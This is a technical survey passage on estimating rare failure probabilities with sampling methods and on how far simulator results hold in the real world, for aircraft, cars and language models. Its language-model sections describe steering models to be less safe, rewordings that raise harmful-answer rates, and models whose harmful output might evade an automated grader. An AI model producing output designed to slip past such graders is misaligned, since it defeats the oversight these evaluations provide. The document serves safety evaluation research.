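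Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency, so they miss consistent errors. A network that overlooks the same pedestrian in sunshine and in rain passes the test. Testers can catch some of these errors with relations that require the output to change, for example that a car should brake harder if the pedestrian is closer. Testers still need some labelled cases or simulated collisions to check whether the network detects the pedestrian.

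## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A search such as adaptive stress testing can show that a system fails, but not how often, because it favours failures. Engineers need the failure rate to compare a system with a limit such as one failure per million encounters. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting also steer simulations towards failure, but engineers can calculate how much this changes the odds and correct for it to estimate the true failure probability.

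### The cost of direct sampling

The simplest estimate comes from running $N$ simulations, with disturbances in their real proportions, and dividing the number of failures by $N$. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the standard deviation of this estimate as a fraction of the true failure probability $p$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

If a system fails with probability $p$ per run, $N$ independent runs produce $Np$ failures on average, and the relative standard error of the estimated probability is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or $100/p$ runs. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that is 100 million runs, or about 32 years at ten seconds each. The $3/p$ rule needs only 3 million runs, all without failure, but it gives an upper limit on $p$, not an estimate.

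A major strength of direct sampling is that its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of disturbances or the shape of the failing region. The faster methods lose some of this independence.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution $q(x)$, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability density of a disturbance sequence $x$, and let $1_F(x)$ be 1 if $x$ causes a failure and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

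$$p = \int 1_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int 1_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over draws from $q$, so engineers can estimate it from $N$ such draws:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1_F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the proposal makes some failure 1,000 times as likely as it really is, each occurrence counts for one thousandth. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every failure that could really happen. Its spread, however, depends heavily on $q$. The ideal proposal is the real distribution restricted to failures:

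$$q^*(x) = \frac{1_F(x)\,p(x)}{p}$$

Every draw from the ideal importance sampling distribution is a failure with a weight of exactly $p$, the failure probability, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can use this distribution directly, since its formula contains the unknown $p$, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

In a made-up example, the only disturbance is a sideways gust $x$ that follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails when $x$ exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about $10^{-6}$. If engineers centre the proposal distribution on 4.75, half of their runs fail, and about 540 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

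Suppose the system also fails in gusts from the other side, when $x$ is below −4.5. These gusts have a probability of $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the true failure probability is $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The proposal produces such a gust about once in $10^{20}$ draws, so the 540 runs will still give an estimate near $10^{-6}$, less than a quarter of the true figure. The calculated error will still be about 10%, because it reflects only the failures that the proposal can reach in practice.

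Engineers often draw some of the samples from the real distribution so that a few enormous weights can't dominate the estimate. If a tenth of the samples come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This would not help here, because 54 gusts drawn from the real distribution would almost never include one from the second group.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal automatically. Engineers choose a family of distributions $q(x;\theta)$, such as normal curves with an adjustable centre $\theta$, and look for the member closest to $q^*$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln\left(q^*(x)/q(x;\theta)\right)$ over draws from $q^*$. Since $q^*$ is fixed, minimising this is the same as maximising the average of $\ln q(x;\theta)$. Importance sampling can estimate that average up to a constant factor, which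 leaves

$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1_F(x_i)\,w(x_i)\,\ln q(x_i;\theta)$$

For a normal curve of fixed width, the best centre is the weighted average of the failing disturbances.

The formula is useless if no run fails, so the method starts with an easier definition of failure. In each round, engineers treat the worst 10% of runs as failures, refit the proposal and simulate again. In the one-sided gust example, the proposal's centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8, just past the real boundary. With 1,000 runs per round, the search uses 3,000 runs before the final estimate.

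*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* also describes a shortcut for systems that learn, which it credits to Uesato and colleagues (2019). Versions of a network saved earlier in training fail more often than the final version and in related ways, so engineers can train a second network on those failures to predict the probability $h(x)$ that a disturbance $x$ causes a failure. If the outcome is partly random even for a fixed $x$, the best proposal distribution is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$. The shortcut is less useful if training removed the old failures and introduced new ones.

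When each simulation is slow, engineers can use a surrogate, a fast statistical model of where the system fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit one in rounds, using it to choose the next simulations. They then estimate the failure probability over the whole operating domain by importance sampling. If the surrogate predicts with high confidence that an untested failing region is safe, the estimate will be too low.

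### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no family of proposals. It breaks a small probability into larger ones that engineers can measure with ordinary sampling. Let $E_1$ contain all encounters that are somewhat dangerous, $E_2$ the more dangerous ones among them, and so on up to $E_L$, the actual failures. Then

$$p = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots P(E_L \mid E_{L-1})$$

For aircraft encounters, the margin $\rho$ from the last section can measure the danger. The procedure, as Beck and Zuev describe it, then works like this:

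1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters, and set the first threshold so that the 100 with the smallest margins fall below it.
2. Starting from each of those 100, create a chain of nine more encounters by making small random changes to the disturbances, one after another. If a change makes a disturbance less likely, keep it only with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one.
3. Simulate each changed encounter. If its margin is above the threshold, discard the changes and count the previous encounter again.
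4. The resulting 1,000 encounters follow the real distribution, restricted to encounters below the threshold. Set the next threshold at their most dangerous tenth and repeat, until at least a tenth of a set are failures.

A run might go as follows, with made-up thresholds:

| Margin at or below | Share of the current set | Probability so far | New simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 0.1 | $10^{-1}$ | 1,000 |
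| 1,700 ft | 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ | 900 |
| 900 ft | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ | 900 |
| 400 ft | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ | 900 |
| 150 ft | 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 900 |
| 0 ft (failure) | 0.3 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 900 |

The estimate is $3 \times 10^{-6}$ from 5,500 simulations. If all the samples were independent, the squared relative errors of the six shares would add up:

$$5 \times \frac{0.9}{1000 \times 0.1} + \frac{0.7}{1000 \times 0.3} \approx 0.047$$

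The square root is about 22%. Direct sampling would need about 7 million runs to do as well.

The real error is larger, because each encounter in a chain resembles the one before it. If every set of 1,000 after the first carried only as much information as 250 independent samples, the error would be about 40%. Direct simulation would still need about 2 million runs to reach the same error.

According to the *Survey*, splitting handles large numbers of disturbances better than the cross-entropy method, but it needs a measure of danger that rises gradually on the way to failure. Suppose a collision-avoidance network has a small fault that makes it order a turn towards an intruder that would otherwise have passed 5,000 feet away. Encounters near the fault look safe, so the first threshold removes them. The later sets contain only descendants of ordinary close passes, and the estimate leaves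 out every collision caused by the fault. The error formula would still give 22%, because it uses only the shares in the table.

### Checking for missed failures

The easiest way to check an estimate is to repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds. If one of five runs finds a cluster of failures that the others missed, the results will differ by more than the calculated error. But if all five runs miss the same failures, their results will be close together and too low.

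Engineers can also check the early stages against direct sampling. In the table, one encounter in 1,000 has a margin of 900 feet or less. A direct run of 100,000 encounters would contain about 100 of these, enough to check the one-in-1,000 estimate and whether splitting produced the same kinds of encounter. This would still leave the last few stages unchecked.

Only a large number of direct runs can bound the probability of failures that a guided method missed. If 3 million direct runs produce no failure, the 3/p rule puts an upper bound of $10^{-6}$ on the total failure probability, wherever the failures lie. In the gust example with failures on both sides, 3 million direct runs would include about ten of the gusts that the proposal missed. This check takes as many runs as importance sampling was meant to save, so it is practical for fairly rare failures but impractical for extremely rare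 ones.

### Driving studies

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete self-driving system on a simulated highway. The researchers trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic and searched for variations in the simulated drivers' behaviour that led to crashes. Their method was 2 to 20 times faster than direct sampling. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), by Norden and two of the same researchers, estimated accident probabilities for OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system.

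*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger speed-up, with testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained the surrounding virtual cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and otherwise to drive as people do. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and provide no information about crashes, so they removed these from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among the virtual cars, and reweighted the results to estimate the natural crash rate.

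The advantage over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer, so these speed-ups do not show which method is better. In the one-sided gust example, a shifted proposal is about 185,000 times faster when the failure probability is one in a million, but it would be only about 290 times faster if the system failed in weaker gusts, with a probability of one in a thousand. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same car and the same traffic model.

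### Rare answers to one question

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get many different answers. A developer who tests each question once may miss a rare harmful answer that some users will receive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. The study used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Five fairly small models each answered every question once by always choosing the most likely token, and 10,000 times by random sampling. Another model graded the answers.

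| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They made the copy by activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. They averaged the activations separately for safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model generated answers. The steered copy refused less often.

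The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Both probabilities are products over all the tokens, so small differences multiply. If the two models differ by 5% on each token in the same direction, their probabilities for a 200-token answer differ by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limited this effect by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by allowing a switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, after which the weight stops changing. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the questions to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point, then used the same settings for all the questions.

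The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers, where direct sampling would usually produce no harmful answer. It had a similar advantage for two other faults, flattery and made-up facts, especially where these were rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model available only through an interface.

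The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000 but provides little evidence about rarer answers. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. That estimate may only mean that the original model would almost never write the particular harmful answers that the steered copy wrote. The original model could still be much more likely to write other kinds of harmful answers.

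Small changes in wording mattered more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. One rewrite of the same question to Phi-4 raised the estimate to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. For another question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rewrite raised Phi-4's estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A tiny failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when a user words the same request differently.

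### Rare prompts

To estimate how often a random prompt causes a failure, a developer needs a probability distribution over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces an artificial one. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the geometry of a small separate model's vocabulary. It then applies multilevel splitting to the 200 numbers. Because RARETRAP needs only the target model's replies, it also works on commercial models.

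The study measured two ways a model can waste computing time: writing at least 20,000 tokens, and repeating itself almost endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each reached by a tenth of the current set of replies. About a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$, based on 3,700 replies. If the samples had been independent, direct sampling would have needed about 100,000 replies for the same accuracy. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of those cases, its hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so it returned no visible text.

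Eshra and colleagues warn that these are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". Real prompts seldom consist of 40 tokens chosen by random geometry. The results also depend heavily on the choice of the small model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B exceeded 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts based on its own vocabulary, but 0.93% of the time with prompts based on the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Keeping the prompt distribution fixed allows comparisons between models, but only for that kind of prompt. Estimating rates in actual use requires realistic prompts, for example from past conversations.

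As a check, they repeated four of the estimates five times each and compared the averages with direct sampling. Each average fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. They also note that ties can bias the result, because when many prompts produce replies of the same length, a threshold cannot separate exactly a tenth of the prompts.

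### Forecasting from the worst questions

Developers test far fewer prompts than users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the test prompts to the larger number. Each test prompt has some probability $p_i$ of making the model produce a specified bad behaviour. The highest $p_i$ in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and the theory predicts how fast.

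Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

They then plot the logarithm of the share of questions that score above $\psi$ against $\psi$. The points for the highest scores should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives the typical worst score among $n$ questions.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions. The riskiest question has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, and the tenth riskiest has one of $10^{-6}$. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by $4/6$. Going from 1,000 to a million questions takes three tenfold increases, which change the exponent from $-4$ to about $-1.2$, so the riskiest of a million questions has a forecast failure probability of about 6.5%.

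The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the riskiest question had a probability of $10^{-5}$, the same calculation would give 0.13%, which is fifty times lower. Fitting the line to more of the top scores reduces this sensitivity but may include questions below the straight part of the curve.

Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, including questions about dangerous chemistry. This is good evidence that the extrapolation can hold over that range when the new questions come from the same source as the tested ones. It would not hold if new users made different kinds of requests or if a new jailbreak spread, because the tested questions contain no information about either.

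Measuring each $p_i$ by repeated sampling took a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues often used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. Angell and colleagues point out that a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, and they suggest using their importance-sampling estimates in such forecasts. They tested this on the 7,725 rewritten questions, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question in the second group must have closely resembled one in the first, which made the test easier than predicting the worst risk among new users' questions.

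### Estimating from activations

Importance sampling over prompts gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one prompt that causes the failure. An alternative is to run the model on ordinary prompts and use the activations to estimate how likely they are to reach values that would cause the failure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on three very small models with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal digits, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. They then tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, allowing each method only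 65,536 runs.

Two of their methods used importance sampling. One sampled individual prompt tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, so it could also find tokens that raised the score only in combination.

The main activation method splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Pairing every first part with every second part turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the top score, much as RoMA does with a classifier's confidence.

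The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. For example, a standard normal variable and its square are uncorrelated, although the first determines the second. The estimate may be too high if the two parts never take extreme values together, because pairing them freely creates combinations that no prompt could produce, and too low if they tend to be extreme together.

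Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate overall than activation methods, and that both were more accurate than direct sampling. They still preferred to keep working on activation methods, because importance sampling depends on finding prompts that cause failures. Finding such prompts is at least as hard as the search used in adversarial training, and the worst failures may be those that no search finds.

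A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), casts some doubt on Wu and Hilton's ranking. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known true values, which would not be available in practice. The adjustment turned zeros into positive numbers. Without it, both importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tended to overestimate.

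Parulekar and Liu also proposed multilevel splitting on activations. They fit a distribution to ordinary activations, then move a set of them step by step towards the region that produces the target token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method did better because it usually overestimated. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates.

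Neither method is precise for a single token. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the method and model, so an individual estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 4, and sometimes by a factor of 1,000. The reference values are also uncertain, since a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

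Like RoMA, both activation methods assume that the rare part of the distribution continues the pattern of the common part. Multilevel splitting can find activations far from any that the model produced in the sample, and perhaps no prompt leads to them. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and do not claim that they certify a model. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on models of practical size.

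### When the grader errs more often than the model

Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful usually takes another language model, which makes mistakes. If it catches a share $s$ of the true failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable answers, the rate that it reports is

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

Even a grader that is right 99.9% of the time, which would be excellent for most uses, can greatly overestimate the rate of rare failures. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader catches every harmful answer but also flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. The reported rate is then about 100 times too high, and only one flagged answer in 101 is harmful.

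With 10,000 answers per question, a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of questions, even if the model never gave a harmful one. That is close to Qwen2.5-7B's 63.9%. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest a lower error rate. If all of its flagged answers were mistakes, the grader would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, mistakes would explain at most 18 percentage points of the figure for any other model. But the error rate may differ between models, since some write refusals that discuss the harmful topic at length and are easier to mistake for harmful answers.

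Importance sampling does not remove the grader's errors, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers. People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers, starting with those with the largest importance weights.

Missed failures are much harder to correct. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the grader misses half of these, people would have to read about 600,000 unflagged answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model might produce harmful answers that evade the grader altogether.

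## When results from a simulator hold in the world

A failure probability of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per encounter, estimated by multilevel splitting, describes simulated aircraft with simulated sensors and pilots. Whether it also describes real flights depends on simulation fidelity, which is how closely the simulator matches the real system and its surroundings in the respects that matter to the claim. For example, crude graphics don't affect tests of the collision-avoidance network, which receives five numbers, but they could invalidate every test of a network that steers by camera.

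*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two kinds of wrong result, false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when a simulator is less demanding than reality, so that real failures never appear in it, and can lead engineers to release a dangerous system. False alarms are failures that appear in the simulator but not in the real system, and they waste engineers' time.

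### Where the mismatch comes from

The simulated physics may be wrong. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small robot car with its simulated copy. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left.

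Simulated sensor data may also differ from real data. A rendered road has cleaner edges and more regular colours than a photographed one. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the driving software the exact position of every obstacle, so these tests don't cover detection.

Human behaviour is harder to model than the behaviour of tyres. In Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X, the simulated pilots followed every advisory after a fixed delay, but real pilots do not always do so. People also react to the system under test. Drivers may learn to cut in front of a car that always yields, and recordings made before such cars existed cannot include this behaviour.

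A simulator that models every situation well may still produce situations in the wrong proportions. Suppose a car fails on one in 1,000 wet trips and one in 100,000 dry trips. If 5% of simulated trips are wet but 20% of real trips are, the simulated failure rate is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, while the real rate is about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$. This error is the easiest to fix, since engineers can reweight the results they already have.

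Reweighting cannot help with situations that nobody modelled. If the simulator never produces a mattress sliding off a lorry, there are no results to reweight.

### Two bounds on the difference

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of complete runs in reality, $Q$ their distribution in the simulator, and $F$ the set of runs that violate the specification. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

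$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Failure is one such event, so

$$|P(F) - Q(F)| \le d(P,Q)$$

Suppose the simulated failure probability is $10^{-7}$ and the distance is 0.001, a remarkably small distance for a traffic simulator. The real failure probability could still be as high as about one in 1,000. To claim a real failure probability of at most $10^{-6}$ from this bound alone, engineers would need a distance of at most $9 \times 10^{-7}$.

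Trivial differences can also make this bound useless. If the road texture in the simulated images never exactly matches a real one, no complete run is possible in both worlds, and the distance is 1. Engineers can avoid this by describing each run more coarsely, for example by recording only how close two vehicles came to each other. The bound still holds as long as that description shows whether the run failed.

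The other bound uses ratios. If no kind of run is more than $C$ times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

$$P(F) \le C\,Q(F)$$

With a simulated failure probability of $10^{-7}$ and $C = 5$, the real one is at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which meets the $10^{-6}$ target. This bound suits rare failures much better, because the allowed error shrinks along with the failure probability. (The ratio of real to simulated probability is the same quantity as the weight in importance sampling, with the simulator as the proposal.)

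However, $C$ can grow very quickly over a long run. If the simulator gives another driver's actual choice a probability that is 10% too low at each of 50 steps, in the sense that the real probability is 1.1 times the simulated one, the ratio for the whole run is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If a real situation never occurs in the simulator, no finite $C$ exists. Engineers can set such runs aside. If they make up a share $\eta$ of real runs, and the ratio is at most $C$ for all others, then

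$$P(F) \le C\,Q(F) + \eta$$

With $\eta = 10^{-4}$, the limit in the example rises from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $10^{-4}$, and nearly all of the new limit comes from situations the simulator lacks.

Engineers usually cannot measure $d$ or $C$ where it matters, because the runs that lead to failure are rare. By the 3/p rule, they would need about 3 million real encounters without a given dangerous pattern to show that the pattern occurs in fewer than one in a million encounters. If the system under test flew all 3 million without a failure, that would support the $10^{-6}$ claim directly, without the simulator.

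Part of $C$ is easier to estimate. Radar tracks of ordinary aircraft and recordings from human-driven cars show how often situations arise, and they can be collected without using the new system. They cannot show how the new system's sensors would respond in those situations, or how people would respond to the system.

### Checking a simulator

Engineers usually check a simulator's components first. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the commands sent to a real car, replayed them to the simulated car, and compared the two cars' distances, turns and braking. To check a simulated camera, engineers can photograph a scene, render the same scene and compare the two images. It is most useful to compare the network's outputs for the two images, since a network may react to a difference that people cannot see.

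A simulation can be inaccurate even when its components are accurate. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) found no statistically significant difference between steering angles in simulation and on a physical track, yet the cars took measurably different paths. Each small steering error changes the next camera image, so errors can build up over a lap.

Engineers therefore also replay logged events. They recreate the starting conditions of a real near-miss and check whether the simulator produces something similar. If the simulated road users only repeat their recorded movements, the replay stops being realistic once the car under test departs from the log. For example, a simulated driver behind the car may run into it when a real driver would have braked. Simulated drivers who react solve this problem, but their reactions need checking too.

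Any remaining uncertainty about the simulator should carry through to the result. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is gravity. With $\mu = 0.7$ that is 29 metres, and with $\mu = 0.6$ it is 34. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, a simulator with $\mu$ fixed at 0.7 shows no collision, but a modest error in the measured friction would reverse that result. Engineers can repeat the tests over the plausible range of friction and report how the failure probability changes.

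They can treat doubt about the whole simulator the same way. Suppose they are 90% sure of their preferred simulator, which gives a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, and give a 10% chance to a harsher one, which gives $10^{-4}$. The weighted average is about $10^{-5}$, a hundred times the preferred simulator's figure. Running the preferred simulator for longer would not reduce this average.

### From simulation to the test track

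The most direct check is to run the same tests in the simulator and in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system whose perception uses neural networks. They built a detailed model of a Californian test track and ran 1,294 simulated tests in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. In 2% of the tests, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

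Fremont and colleagues ran seven of these cases on a track, for a total of 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs.

Picking cases by simulation clearly helped. If the track had matched the simulator, eight cases picked at random would have produced 0.16 unsafe runs on average. There is weaker evidence that cases judged safe in simulation are also safe on the track. The 15 runs were repeats of five cases, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, one unsafe run would be consistent with a true unsafe rate as high as 28%. That run was a very near miss, with a closest distance of 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

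Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths by the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in space or time. A path that is one metre off at a single point, or one second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The distances between real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4.

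If this distance were limited, a guarantee could transfer without the two probability bounds. For example, if every real path were within 5 metres of its simulated one, a car that stayed 7.5 metres from the pedestrian in simulation would stay at least 2.5 metres away in reality (ignoring errors in timing). None of the seven simulated cases had that much room, and Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

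Stocco and colleagues ran far more tests by using a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They trained three lane-keeping networks on simulated driving and three matching ones on real driving, then disturbed the camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and similar effects. Of 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 58% produced equally severe failures in simulation and reality, or no failure in either. Failures were worse in reality for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. Of 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track.

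The simulation still helped choose which physical tests to run. Stocco and colleagues measured how much each network's steering varied when they randomly switched off some of its nodes, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Physically testing only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

The researchers also tested attacks that add a calculated pattern to every camera image. None of the 36 attack settings did more harm in reality than in simulation, so they concluded that developers could test such attacks in simulation alone. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one type of attack, added the pattern digitally even on the physical car, and used differently trained networks in simulation and in reality.

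### One car in four settings

Lambertenghi and colleagues designed their 2025 study to find the cause of such mismatches. They tested two driving systems on another small car. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system uses conventional algorithms to detect obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path around them and follow it. Each system drove in full simulation, in a real car that received simulated sensor data, in a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data (mixed reality), and in a real car with nothing simulated.

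All the runs on an easy course succeeded. The failures on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room were:

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
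| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the same network, full simulation predicted failures on the harder course that did not happen in reality and missed real failures in the unfamiliar room. It also ranked the two systems in the wrong order on the harder course. Using a real car with simulated sensor data did not correct the ranking, so the images seem to have mattered more than the physics.

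To confirm this for the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, which suggests that obstacle detection caused the real-world failures.

The samples are small. If the failure rates were equal, four failures in eight runs against none in eight would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the results for the end-to-end system on the harder course are very unlikely to be due to chance, and mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. However, it needs a physical car and runs no faster than real time, so it cannot produce millions of tests.

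### Verified in simulation, then flown

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested whether a statistical guarantee from a simulator is useful on hardware. They trained neural controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a quadrotor. After each round of training, they simulated the controller from random starting states with random disturbances, and accepted it only if no run violated a safety limit. They then enlarged the set of starting states and repeated the process.

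The method guarantees with 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated scenarios lead to a violation. By the formula behind the 3/p rule, this requires 459 runs without a violation. The confidence applies to a single attempt, but the method retrains the controller and tries again after each failure. Unless engineers correct for these repeated attempts, testing 20 inadequate controllers could carry up to an 18% chance of approving one.

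For the quadrotor, the final set of starting states was 224 times larger than the set from which Curcio and colleagues could prove a simpler controller safe. The neural controllers then completed a course in a real flight cage, even with a powerful fan blowing at the quadrotor. The simpler controller failed in the fan's wind despite its proof, because the proof assumed a linear model of the quadrotor. A proof about a physical system, like a test in a simulator, may therefore not hold in the world.

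The statistical guarantee covers only the simulated disturbances, which did not include the fan, so it does not explain why the neural controllers succeeded. Two quadrotor controllers from the first round of training had also passed verification, yet both failed the course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified set is essential for transfer to hardware. A large verified set may be a useful sign, but the later controllers had also trained for longer on more varied scenarios, which could explain their success equally well.

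### Comparing one simulator with another

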